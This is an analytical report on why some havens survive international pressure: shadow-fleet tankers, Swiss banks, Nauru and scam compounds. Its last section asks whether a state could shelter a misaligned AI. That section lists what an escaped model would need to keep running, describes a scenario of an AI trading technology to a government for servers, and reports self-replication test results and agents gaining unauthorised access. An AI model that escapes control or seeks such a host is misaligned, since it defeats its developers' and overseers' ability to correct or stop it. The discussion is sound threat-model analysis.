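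### Boarding a ship without a nationality

A false flag is cheap, but a ship that flies one loses its legal protection. If the country named on the certificate denies having registered the ship, the ship is stateless. Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless. RUSI adds that stateless ships lack the right of innocent passage, which lets other ships sail through a country's coastal waters. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala, which flew the flag of Djibouti, after finding that Djibouti had not registered it.

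Such operations became much more common from late 2025. Windward dates the first American boardings off Venezuela to November, although Washington announced its first seizure, of the tanker Skipper, on 10 December. European countries followed, and Windward counted 13 tankers boarded and detained in European or British coastal waters in the first half of 2026. Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026) cites a similar Reuters count of more than a dozen seizures by European countries since the start of the year. Britain had only supported other countries' operations until 14 June, when Royal Marines boarded the Smyrtos in the English Channel, according to The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026).

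EU naval missions also began checking flags at sea. By the end of August they had boarded six tankers (Schuler, 2026, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*). On 13 November they boarded the Midag in the Mediterranean and found that its flag was false. On 1 December Spanish sailors boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, and the mission confirmed that the ship had no nationality.

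Both ships then sailed on. Article 110 allows a warship to check a ship's nationality, but does not automatically allow it to seize the ship for breaking sanctions, as gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains. A government that detains a tanker must also justify keeping it, pay for its upkeep and decide what to do with the oil and the crew, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). The information from a boarding can support new sanctions or action in the ship's next port. But if owners learn that a navy will photograph their forged papers and leave, boardings will not deter them much. Detention in coastal waters, where states have more power, is a more serious threat.

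### The Russian flag

In January 2026, while the US Coast Guard was chasing the tanker Bella 1 in the North Atlantic, its crew renamed it Marinera and claimed Russian registration. American forces boarded it anyway, and the US and British governments argued that a ship could not acquire a new nationality during a chase.

Other tankers changed flags before anybody was chasing them. Windward counts 69 sanctioned ships that have moved to the Russian registry since November 2025. By mid-2026, more than a fifth of the roughly 1,000 tankers under Western sanctions flew the Russian flag, more than flew any other.

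A real Russian flag removes the legal ground for boarding a ship as stateless. Russia may also treat the boarding as an attack on its own authority and respond with force, which could start a military confrontation. Boarding a tanker with a forged Zimbabwean certificate would not carry that risk. Russia had already shown in 2025 that it would protect some tankers, when it sent a fighter jet to escort the Jaguar and a missile-armed corvette to escort two others. It also detained a Greek-owned tanker, the Green Admire, as it was leaving an Estonian port.

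Windward says the shift is accelerating, whereas RUSI found that registrations slowed after January. RUSI was writing before Britain's first boarding in June, so the shift may have picked up again. RUSI doubts that Russia wants to flag the whole fleet. As the flag state, Russia would be answerable if a rusting tanker caused a large oil spill, and it could no longer deny its connection to these ships. It also wants to look respectable at the IMO, where it campaigned for a seat on the governing council in 2025.

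The move also has drawbacks for Western governments. Owners of Russian-flagged tankers are even less likely to use Western insurance or finance, so these governments lose some of their remaining influence over the ships. The ships may also become harder to track. Russia has stopped sharing some of its ships' restricted tracking data with other governments, according to PortNews' *Russia cuts ship-tracking data access and pushes for tighter global controls*.

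*From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* argues that states may refuse to recognise the flags of countries that are unwilling, rather than merely unable, to control their ships. This argument could help against a small registry that knowingly shelters dangerous tankers. But it would also let each navy judge other countries' motives, which the Saiga ruling seems to discourage, and it wouldn't make it safer to board a ship with a Russian escort.

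### When every port is willing

Port state control works only if a ship visits a port where inspectors want to stop it. A tanker can load in Russia and unload in India or China without calling at a European port. Officials in those ports may check its lifeboats and engines, but they have no duty to enforce Western sanctions, and their governments want the oil to arrive. In May 2026 the Midag, then called the Midas and registered in Panama, loaded at Kozmino on Russia's Pacific coast. The United States imposed sanctions on it later that month for carrying Iranian oil, and by July it was claiming Zimbabwe's flag. It spent three months off Sri Lanka before sailing through the Suez Canal.

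The ratings also stop working when a registry's ships avoid European ports. The registry may have too few inspections there to receive a rating, and a place on the black list means little to an owner who never planned to use those ports.

European countries have tried to gain some of the same influence over tankers in transit. By July 2025 Britain had reportedly asked 343 ships passing through the English Channel to show proof of insurance. Answering is voluntary. Ships that also need European ports have a reason to reply, but others can avoid the Channel. In August 2025 the Blue, a sanctioned tanker falsely flying Benin's flag, appeared off Ireland, presumably to avoid the British checks. Windward later tracked 11 Cameroon-flagged ships that sailed around Great Britain instead, adding hundreds of nautical miles to their voyages.

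New rules for registries are unlikely to change much by themselves. In April 2026 the IMO approved guidelines on checking owners and documents, but no binding international framework governs ship registration, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). RUSI would prefer the FATF to examine registries in its country evaluations. This might have worked on Cameroon, which was on the FATF's grey list while it registered these tankers. But RUSI concedes that the FATF's mandate here covers only UN sanctions, such as those on North Korea, so any effect on Russian oil would be indirect. RUSI also proposes a British and EU list of high-risk registries that banks and insurers could use. The list would hurt a registry only if its customers needed those banks and insurers.

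Many ships in the Russian trade still do. Greek-owned tankers reportedly carried 35% of Russia's oil shipments in January 2026, according to C4ADS, and European governments have far more power over them than over the Midag. The European Commission proposed banning Greek and other European companies from the trade altogether. Greece and Malta objected, partly because the business might go to companies outside the EU, and the EU has put the ban on hold until the G7 agrees.

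## Why do some holdouts persist while others give way?

Dependence on foreign services, which gives European governments power over Greek shipowners, also explains much of what happened to holdouts in all four regimes. Switzerland and Nauru gave in when the United States threatened their banks' access to its financial system. Iran and North Korea had already lost most of that access, and no other country controls anything the United States needs as badly. Armed groups hold much of the land on Myanmar's border with Thailand, so even a willing government might be unable to close a haven there.

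| Regime | What moves | Main holdouts | What they gain | Chokepoint | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Deposits and company profits | Small havens, Switzerland, later the United States | Fees, deposits and tax revenue | Payments from the United States | Most havens agreed to report accounts, but the United States stayed out |
| Money laundering | Payments and company identities | Iran, North Korea, Myanmar | Freedom to fund allies or protect illegal income | Accounts at foreign banks | Many listed states reformed, but Iran and North Korea did not |
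| Ransomware | Criminals, servers and ransoms | Russia | Possible favours from hackers, at little cost to Russians | Exchanges that cash out ransoms, and foreign travel | Some gangs collapsed and new ones formed |
| Ship registration | Ships' legal nationality | Small registries, Russia | Registration fees and oil exports | Port entry and insurance | Large registries improved, and many sanctioned tankers changed flags |

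The table covers only a few cases, which are well known partly because the pressure on them was dramatic. A haven that closed quietly, or that nobody has noticed, would be missing from it. Governments also tend to pick targets they expect to give in, so the successes probably make pressure look more effective than it would be against a typical holdout.

### Four kinds of holdout

Small states that sell legal privileges mainly want money. They include tax havens, states that sell ship registration, and formerly Nauru, which sold banking licences. These states usually give way most easily, because their customers need foreign banks or ports to accept what they have bought. Switzerland sold bank secrecy from a much stronger position, but its banks had more business abroad to lose.

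Heavily sanctioned states have less left to lose. Suppose normal access to foreign banks is worth 100 to a government, and sanctions have already taken away 90. Another round of sanctions can take away at most 10, while lifting the old ones could restore 90. Offering relief is therefore a stronger incentive than threatening more sanctions, but only if the government believes the offer. Iran has good reason to doubt that foreign banks would come back.

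Great powers can exempt themselves, as the United States has done from account reporting and part of the minimum tax. Other countries can hardly threaten to cut it off from the dollar, since the dollar is its own currency.

Finally, some governments don't control the territory where the activity takes place.

Some countries fit more than one description. Russia is under heavy sanctions and has a navy that can escort its tankers. Myanmar's government is on the FATF's black list and doesn't control all of its borderlands.

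### How American prosecutors opened Swiss banks

For decades, Swiss policy on exchanging tax information upheld bank secrecy (Pitteloud and Oberson, 2025, *The Fight Against Tax Havens, Bank Secrecy, and Base Erosion*). The Swiss government could refuse when American officials asked it to change its rules, so prosecutors went after a bank instead.

In February 2009, US prosecutors charged UBS, the largest Swiss bank, with conspiring to defraud the United States by helping 17,000 Americans hide their accounts. They agreed to defer the case for 18 months if UBS cooperated. UBS paid $780 million and admitted that it had fostered tax evasion from 2000 to 2007. According to the US Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the Swiss financial regulator ordered the bank to hand over the names of some American customers immediately.

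Emmenegger (2017), in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters*, explains why the threat to indict UBS worked on the Swiss government as well as the bank. Swiss banks depended on access to the American market, and the Swiss economy depended on its largest banks. The financial crisis made an indictment especially dangerous. The government might have defended secrecy against a diplomatic complaint, but now it had to weigh secrecy against the possible collapse of UBS.

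UBS first disclosed more than 250 clients and later gave information on another 4,450 accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *Justice Dept. drops 'most significant tax case' in U.S. history* (2010). Even if each account belonged to a different person, these disclosures left out more than 70% of the 17,000 clients. But clients couldn't be sure whether the bank would name them. The US Department of Justice warned that anyone whose details reached the tax authority through the UBS agreement could no longer use its voluntary disclosure programme. This gave clients a reason to come forward first, and many did. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2010 because UBS had kept its side of the agreement.

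A prosecution requires evidence against a particular bank, whereas under FATCA any foreign bank that didn't report its American customers faced the 30% withholding tax.

Suppose a Swiss bank receives $100 million a year in American dividends and interest on behalf of customers around the world, and earns $5 million a year from Americans hiding money. If the bank refuses to report the Americans, the tax takes $30 million, mostly from customers who have nothing to do with American tax evasion. Those customers would move to another bank, so it makes sense to report the Americans. A bank in Singapore with the same business would face the same choice. Americans therefore couldn't escape by moving their money to another haven, as French depositors could after the treaties of 2009.

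FATCA worked without a treaty among all states because the United States controlled payments from American sources and could set its own conditions for them. It still needed some help from other governments. Swiss law stopped banks from complying with parts of FATCA, so the United States and Switzerland signed a bilateral agreement that let Swiss banks report directly to the American tax authority.

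The Swiss government openly explained why it accepted FATCA in *Switzerland and United States announce declaration on FATCA implementation*. It said that refusal would have brought the 30% tax and probably led foreign institutions to stop dealing with Swiss ones. Switzerland would then have been shut out of the world's largest capital market.

FATCA protects only American tax revenue, and it poses little threat to a bank whose customers own no American assets. Denmark could not have applied the same pressure, because few foreign banks need payments from Denmark. American pressure was also not the only reason Swiss secrecy ended, since the G20 was threatening havens with sanctions in the same year.

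Switzerland also supplied information for years without receiving the equivalent from the United States. A new agreement signed in June 2024 should change that. According to the Swiss Bankers Association's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)*, the Swiss tax administration will receive American data, and the changeover is expected in 2027.

### Nauru and its 400 banks

Nauru, a Pacific island of about ten square miles, had some 12,000 people in 2003. Phosphate mining had once made it rich, but waste, bad investments and fraud had used up most of the money, and the mines were nearly exhausted. Electricity, water and telephones worked only some of the time. The government borrowed heavily and raised money by selling passports and banking licences to foreigners.

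By 2000 Nauru had licensed 400 offshore banks. According to a US Treasury notice in the Federal Register (2003), they were housed on the island in a single wooden building of 1,000 square feet. These were shell banks, with a licence but no real office in any country. They kept no records that an investigator could inspect, and Nauru generally barred them from dealing with its residents or in the currency it used. A licence let a customer call a company a bank, which was valuable only if real banks elsewhere would accept its payments.

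The FATF listed Nauru as non-cooperative in June 2000 and threatened countermeasures a year later. In August 2001 Nauru complied on paper, passing a law against money laundering that didn't apply to its offshore banks. It amended the law that December, but still had no adequate system for licensing and supervising the banks. The FATF called for countermeasures, and 27 of its members, including the whole G7, required stricter identification of customers from Nauru and closer reporting of payments. Nauru continued to license shell banks.

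American measures threatened the value of Nauru's bank licences. A September 2002 rule barred American banks from holding accounts for foreign shell banks, wherever they were licensed. That December, the US Treasury named Nauru and Ukraine as money-laundering concerns, the first time it had used this power. In April 2003, it proposed barring American financial institutions from holding accounts for any bank licensed by Nauru except the central bank.

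Nauru had reportedly agreed to give up offshore banking before that proposal was published. RNZ's *US pressure said to have led to Nauru dropping passport sales* (2003) cites an Australian newspaper's report that Nauru agreed in the hope of getting enough aid to escape bankruptcy. In June, a new government announced that it had revoked 139 licences and kept only the central bank's, according to RNZ's *Nauru revokes 139 offshore banking licenses* (2003).

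Under a 2004 law, the offshore licences then expired and could not be renewed. The FATF lifted its countermeasures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the list a year later. The United States never put its proposed ban into force, and FinCEN's *Withdrawal of the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Against the Republic of Nauru* (2008) formally abandoned it.

Some of the banks kept operating after their licences ended. ICC's *Black-listed Nauru banks re-emerging* (2005) warned that several seemed to be active again and trying to disguise where they came from. Nauru could stop issuing licences, but it had never supervised the licence holders.

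It isn't possible to say how much of Nauru's surrender was due to the threat and how much to the hope of aid. Two years of FATF pressure had produced only weak laws, so the American measures probably mattered a great deal. The island was also close to bankruptcy, and a richer one might have held out longer.

### Scam compounds on Myanmar's border

Militias controlled the land where scam compounds operated in Myanmar's Karen State, just across the border from Thailand. Thailand cut off the compounds' electricity and internet connections, and China sent a senior police official to press for their closure.

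KK Park, one of the best-known scam centres, no longer operates. The Thai news site MGR Online reports that at least 635 buildings were demolished, the last on 25 July 2026, and that Myanmar's army now uses the site as a base. Between 3,000 and 5,000 foreigners had lived there. Soldiers arrested some of them and at least 1,500 swam across the river to Thailand, but those who heard about the operation early enough moved their equipment to other towns.

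The demolitions at nearby Shwe Kokko are less convincing. The authorities said in June that they had demolished 56 high-rise buildings. A resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said that these had long been empty and that the crews avoided buildings still in use. The same outlet's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reported in September that a militia was escorting scammers from Shwe Kokko to new premises every day.

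Other gangs have moved into the hills. Karen News' *Global Crime Syndicates Cast a Dark Shadow Over Myanmar's Sacred Mount Mulayit* (2026) describes at least three compounds around the mountain and three more near the headquarters of the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group that has a ceasefire with the military. Senior officers reportedly lease out the land and protect the gangs. The scammers work in tents and air-conditioned shipping containers, which they can pack up quickly. They have replaced Thai electricity with generators and solar panels, and Thai internet with smuggled Starlink satellite dishes.

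These reports rely heavily on local witnesses, whose accounts outsiders can't easily check. But they agree that the gangs are moving, and the government's own raids suggest that many remain. On 27 November soldiers detained 35 people in Tachileik, a border town in a different part of the country, according to The Thaiger's *Myanmar arrests 26 Thais over alleged illegal gambling work*. Nine were suspected of online scams and the rest of working for gambling websites.

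Weakness alone is too generous an explanation. Another MGR Online article reports that the government invited militia leaders linked to the scams to the capital for peace talks, and that gangs have moved to cities under its control, including Mandalay and Yangon. An army fighting a civil war may prefer to keep a militia friendly, even if it could close that militia's compounds.

### Cambodia's crackdown

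Cambodia is a useful contrast because its government controls most of its territory. Between July 2025 and the end of October 2026, the authorities took action at 972 suspected sites, charged 5,032 people and sent home 23,760 foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia revokes 18 Prince-linked casino licences as scam crackdown rolls on*. They also froze more than $300 million in bank accounts and revoked the licences of 18 casinos linked to the Prince Group network, which is under American sanctions.

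The official figures need some caution. Báo Gia Lai's *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026) reports that 5,778 people had been charged by the end of September. That is more than the total reported a month later, so the two counts must use different definitions or one of them is wrong. Officials say they have closed every large compound, but CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) notes that they have never published a full list of the sites they raided.

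Still, a UN official who works on crime in the region has praised Cambodia's crackdown, and thousands of detentions are hard to dismiss as a show. They also suggest that Cambodia could have acted earlier. Four of its cases involve 15 officials and police officers suspected of helping the scammers, which may partly explain why it didn't. The authorities now say that gangs are moving within the country, into rented houses, guest houses and even cafés. A small team in a flat is harder to find than a compound, but it presumably can't hold hundreds of workers captive.

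### Which pressure works on which holdout?

| Means | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Denying market access | Small states and banks that need foreign customers | States already cut off, and the United States |
| Payment | Poor governments that can close the business | Governments that don't control the territory |
| Joint offers | Havens that compete for the same customers | States with political or military motives |
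| Action against users and intermediaries | People who travel, or who need foreign companies | People who can stay at home and replace their suppliers |
| Force | Stateless ships and weakly defended sites | States that can fight back |

Denying market access has the best record, but the access has to matter to someone who can change the policy. It worked in Switzerland because the government needed UBS. In Iran, the importers who suffer most have little say. Militia officers in Myanmar who rent land to scammers may not care whether a bank in Yangon can make payments abroad.

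Paying a haven to stop can be cheap when the haven is tiny. Aid of $12 million a year would have been worth $1,000 to each person in Nauru, and few donors would have noticed the cost. But other poor islands might start selling licences in order to be paid to stop. Payment also works only if the recipient can end the activity. If a foreign government paid one militia to close its compounds, the gangs could rent land from another.

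A joint offer, made to all havens at once, removes the advantage of being the last one open. FATCA was a joint demand in practice, because every bank faced the same terms at about the same time. Joint offers don't address the motives of Russia or North Korea, which are not competing with other states for customers.

Cooperating states can go after users and intermediaries without the haven's consent. The threat of exposure brought American tax evaders forward, and arrests abroad have caught ransomware suspects whom Russia would never have extradited. The United States has imposed sanctions on several militia leaders in Karen State and offered up to $10 million for information about one large scam network there. Pursuing users and intermediaries is the most widely applicable of the five means, since almost every haven has customers or suppliers elsewhere. However, others take over the work,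 so police have to keep going.

Force has closed individual sites. In December 2025 Thai troops attacked and occupied O'Smach, a scam compound in Cambodia, and they were still there in September. Thailand says it attacked because Cambodia was using the compound as a military base, and that it discovered the scam operation afterwards. Cambodia's prime minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *Cambodia accuses Thailand of using scam crackdowns as excuse for attacks*, accused Thailand of using the fight against scams as a pretext to occupy Cambodian land. Whichever account is right, accepting force against havens gives governments an excuse to invade their neighbours and makes police cooperation between them less likely.

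### Three explanations for persistence

If havens earn more as their rivals close, the last ones should be the hardest to shut. This fits the United States, whose share of offshore wealth has grown since most other financial centres began to report accounts. It doesn't fit Nauru, which closed its banks when it was, by RNZ's account, the only country facing full financial sanctions for money laundering. The closure of rival havens doesn't make a licence more valuable if foreign banks won't deal with its holder. The explanation doesn't fit Russia either, because it doesn't charge ransomware gangs an official fee for staying there. Laffitte argues that reforms should make it more expensive for tax havens to invent new legal devices, but this wouldn't affect a government with other motives.

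Protection by a powerful patron explains why navies hesitate to board tankers that fly the Russian flag, but it doesn't explain the scam compounds well. China, the strongest power in the region, wanted them closed, and the gangs survived with the help of local militias. The gangs may have reduced the pressure from China by choosing victims elsewhere. NOWnews' *緬甸KK園區拆了還沒完！外媒揭詐騙換地重組 社群平台公開招人* summarises an analysis by The Irrawaddy of more than 9,300 scam job advertisements from the Myawaddy area, of which about 84% specified American targets and 14% European ones. Russian ransomware gangs avoid Russian victims for a similar reason. But without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether the scammers changed their targets because of Chinese pressure. A patron can also push a haven to comply. Britain's overseas territories belong to a G7 country, yet they have adopted many of the rules they once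 avoided.

The remaining explanation is demand from inside the cooperating states. Greek shipowners want to carry Russian oil, and wealthy people in many countries want to hide money. Such customers often have political influence at home, which helps explain why governments leave gaps open. But demand doesn't explain why Switzerland gave way, since plenty of Americans still wanted secret accounts in 2009. It also doesn't explain why scam compounds persist, since their victims never wanted to do business with them. The compounds depend on cooperating countries for supplies instead. Trucks registered in Thailand still bring them building materials and heavy machinery from the border town of Mae Sot, months after the Thai government cut off the compounds' electricity.

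## Could a state shelter a misaligned AI, and would it?

The scam compounds on Myanmar's border depend on generators, satellite dishes, smuggled supplies and protection from local militias. A misaligned AI outside its developer's control would need much the same, plus advanced chips, which few countries have in large numbers. A government could provide most of this. Whether one would is debatable, because the evidence consists of thought experiments, tests in controlled settings and some recent incidents that involved escape more than shelter.

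### Five things it would need

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and some software to run it. A one-terabyte file would cross a one-gigabit internet connection in a little over two hours, and each further copy would cost almost nothing. But the model can't run until somebody loads it onto suitable chips. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single running copy of a model this size would need at least 13 of them.

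| Need | Could a haven supply it alone? |
|---|---|
| Compute | Only if it already has chips, because hardly any country can make them |
| Power | Yes for a few thousand chips, and for more if it has gas or spare capacity |
| Network access | At home, yes, but links abroad depend on cables and satellites that others partly control |
| Income | From its own budget, yes, but money from abroad has to get past foreign banks and exchanges |
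| Human help | Yes |

Power may not be much of an obstacle. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 1,000 chips need 1.4 megawatts, which a few diesel generators can produce. Larger sites take more planning, but Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, note that developers can install gas turbines within weeks, while a new transmission line in a rich country can take four to eight years. A host with its own gas could run a site without the grid.

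A government can most easily provide human help, which the AI would need to replace broken parts, guard the building and turn away inspectors. Money is harder to provide if it has to come from abroad, although North Korea has brought in a lot by stealing cryptocurrency. An AI might also earn money through a company with a human front man, in a place with few checks on who owns companies. A host that only wanted weapons research, for example, could pay the bills itself and would hardly need a foreign internet connection.

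### Where the chips are

About 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks chips and data centres. Xie and colleagues counted data centres instead and found a similar pattern: 67% of the 13.8 gigawatts of AI capacity they identified worldwide in 2024 was American, and they expect this to reach 73% in 2030. Their inventory relies on public evidence, so it would omit a secret site. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise warns that figures for China cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

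A few companies make most of the world's AI chips and own most of its AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. American companies also run many of the large sites abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American operators accounted for 18% of the projects and 48% of the investment. It could not identify the operator of about half the projects, so the true shares may be higher.

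None of the classic havens owns much compute. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region would host over 90% of the AI compute that leading firms are planning. A state that wanted to build its own chips would also struggle. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

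But chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total and roughly 4% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, and this gap is one sign of smuggling.

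A haven could need far fewer chips. The 1,000 chips in the example are 0.15% of the median smuggling estimate, and they could run about 75 copies of the one-terabyte model at once. The number needed may also fall. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The concentration of compute therefore makes it very hard for a small state to help an AI train a more powerful successor, but keeping an existing AI running would be much less hard.

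A host might not need its own chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. The haven could supply only a company, a bank account and a plausible story, while the AI ran on rented machines in Virginia or Frankfurt. This arrangement is cheaper, but the owner of the machines can switch them off once it realises who the customer is.

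### Why a government might agree

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, how misaligned systems might take power. One possibility Shulman raised was that a state would shelter them. He argued that if the great powers distrust one another, countries that have fallen behind might give up a lot for access to the best AI. An escaped system could approach such a government and offer technology to help the country catch up, in return for server farms or workers to build them. Shulman mentioned North Korea as a possible partner, and also Russia and China.

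Shulman's published account of a state sheltering a misaligned AI is hypothetical, and it assumes an AI far better than any human at negotiation and research. Shulman also acknowledged that the AI and the government would have trouble trusting each other, although the AI could hand over something useful early so that the government could check that it worked.

Profit alone would be a weak motive if many states were willing to host the AI. It needs only one host at a time, so they would undercut each other, much as tax havens do in Elsayyad and Konrad's model. The last state still willing could charge the most. The comparison isn't exact, because software can run in several countries at once and no host could be sure of having the only copy.

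Military and intelligence uses are a stronger motive. Leaked chats suggest that Russia's security service gave hacking jobs to the Conti gang, and a government that uses criminal hackers would presumably welcome a more capable one. A poor country with a powerful neighbour might see an AI as its only chance of defending itself.

The government might also think it controlled the AI because it would own the building and could cut the power, but that confidence would be hard to justify. The developer knew the system best and had its own off switch, yet still lost control. The host would have fewer experts and probably less time to judge whether the AI was obedient.

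Finally, a government might shelter a misaligned AI without knowing it. Patel imagined an AI posing as a criminal group that wanted a server farm because Amazon's cloud business would not rent to it. Nauru licensed 400 banks without supervising any of them, and a ministry that approves a data centre may know as little about the software inside. A state could also steal a model from a foreign laboratory, believing it was an ordinary tool. Ignorance seems the most likely of these routes, because nobody has to make a decision they know is reckless.

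Patel doubted that any government would knowingly help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. His doubt is more convincing for secure governments than for shaky ones. Suppose a regime has a 50% chance of surviving the next ten years. An AI's help would raise this to 80%, but with a separate 20% risk that the AI itself overthrows the regime. The regime's overall chance of survival would then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so a ruler who cares only about staying in power would accept. A regime that already has a 95% chance would be worse off, because even if the AI's help raised this to 98%, the same 20% risk would bring it down to about 78%.

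The insecure regime would accept any risk of betrayal below 37.5%, but the secure one would accept only a risk below about 3%. These figures are invented, and a real ruler could only guess at the risk. They also leave out the effects on everyone else, which a ruler might ignore too.

Shulman compared the AI's allies to the local peoples who fought beside the Spanish against the Aztecs. These peoples made up most of the army that overthrew the empire, and the Spanish later subjugated them too. Patel added the Indian kingdoms that sided with the East India Company against their rivals. The examples show that shrewd rulers can make the mistake of allying with outsiders, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because historical accounts are less likely to include rulers who sent the outsiders away.

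### How an AI differs from a ransomware gang

Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs that attack foreigners and spare Russians is probably the closest existing parallel. A sheltered AI could follow the same rule and do no harm in its host country, perhaps for years.

The gangs, however, have lasting reasons to keep to this rule. Their leaders live in Russia and can go to prison there if they break it. They want to get rich and have no prospect of replacing the government. An AI with copies abroad could lose every server in the host country and still keep operating. The host could rely on its good behaviour only while the AI depended on the host, and the AI would be making the deal to become less dependent.

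A host government could try to stay in control of the AI by limiting the number of chips, keeping the AI off the internet and not letting it operate anything physical. Each precaution also makes the AI less useful. The government would be most tempted to relax them if the early results were good, or if it thought a rival had a similar system and fewer scruples.

The risk to the host does change the politics. Shulman pointed out that the United States, the EU, Russia and China all have an interest in preventing AI from overthrowing their governments. They have no such common interest in stopping ransomware, since Russia loses little when a hospital in Ohio can't open its files. Other governments could therefore try to persuade a host that sheltering the AI put the host itself in danger, an argument nobody could have made to the Cayman Islands about bank secrecy.

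### Could people copy what the AI does?

If misaligned AIs get loose, people may still have aligned ones working for them. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the idea that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, people with aligned AI could use a matching one. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too.

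To see why the assumption would be reassuring, suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If every group can do whatever the AI does, equally well, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole keep about 99%. They can keep most of the influence over the future without having to find and destroy the AI.

Havens seem to make this assumption less plausible. An AI that ignores the law could use an anonymous company, an exchange that launders ransoms or a government under sanctions. A pension fund with an equally capable AI can't use them, or at least shouldn't. This point about havens is inferred from how they work and doesn't come from Christiano's essay, but the broader worry that people with scruples may lose to competitors without them has already come up in the debate about the assumption.

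How much a haven matters depends on the size and duration of the advantage it gives the AI. If havens let the AI's resources grow by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 5%, the AI would need about 99 years to go from 1% to 50% of all resources. If they let it double its resources relative to everyone else's each year, it would need less than seven years. A small advantage would leave governments plenty of time to react, as long as they noticed it.

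Law-abiding people can also do things that a fugitive can't, such as sign contracts, borrow from large banks, buy chips directly from the manufacturer and ask the police for help. They don't need a haven if they can gain the same influence legally, and for most purposes the legal route is cheaper. Havens are useful to people whom the ordinary economy would reject, and they charge for it. On balance, havens probably do more to keep a misaligned AI able to compete than to give it an advantage over law-abiding people.

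The assumption looks weaker where the AI's aim is to destroy something. Defenders can't undo a successful attack on a power grid by growing their share of the economy. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs (AIs with broad, human-like abilities) would often fail to stop dangerous ones. Attack may be easier than defence, he says, and people may not trust the well-behaved systems enough to let them act. A haven would make defence harder by giving the attacker somewhere to prepare.

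*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* is more hopeful about defence. If defensive AI became good enough in the areas that matter most, the world would depend less on difficult agreements between governments. But the paper also notes a common problem with defence: the defender has to protect many weak points, while the attacker needs only one.

### What tests and incidents have found

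The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet without help. The tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute and staying there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025.

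The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. For example, if each of the four stages had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). An AI could keep trying, but each failed attempt might alert someone.

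Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* highlights another reassuring finding, that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the findings come from controlled tests and are neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. The findings are also more than a year old, and the scores were rising quickly when AISI measured them.

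These tests measure how well an AI manages without a willing host, so they are weaker evidence about havens than they seem. A host would handle the stages where models struggled. A government that wanted the AI on its servers would load the weights itself and leave the AI running. In the example, a host makes success at the last two stages almost certain, which raises the overall chance of success from 13% to about 36% (0.6²). If the government had also stolen the weights, the AI would hardly need any of these skills.

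In 2026, AI laboratories' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) gained access to outside systems without authorisation, so unauthorised action is not confined to artificial tests. These incidents are better evidence about how an AI might escape than about where it could keep running afterwards, because a company that finds an intruder on its servers tries to remove it, whereas a host would try to keep it.

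Even a successful escape might not be a catastrophe. For an AI that can replicate by itself, AISI describes outcomes ranging from something like a very persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks. A haven matters most in the more serious cases, because they take longer to prepare and give the authorities more reason to hunt for the servers.

### Reasons to doubt that havens matter

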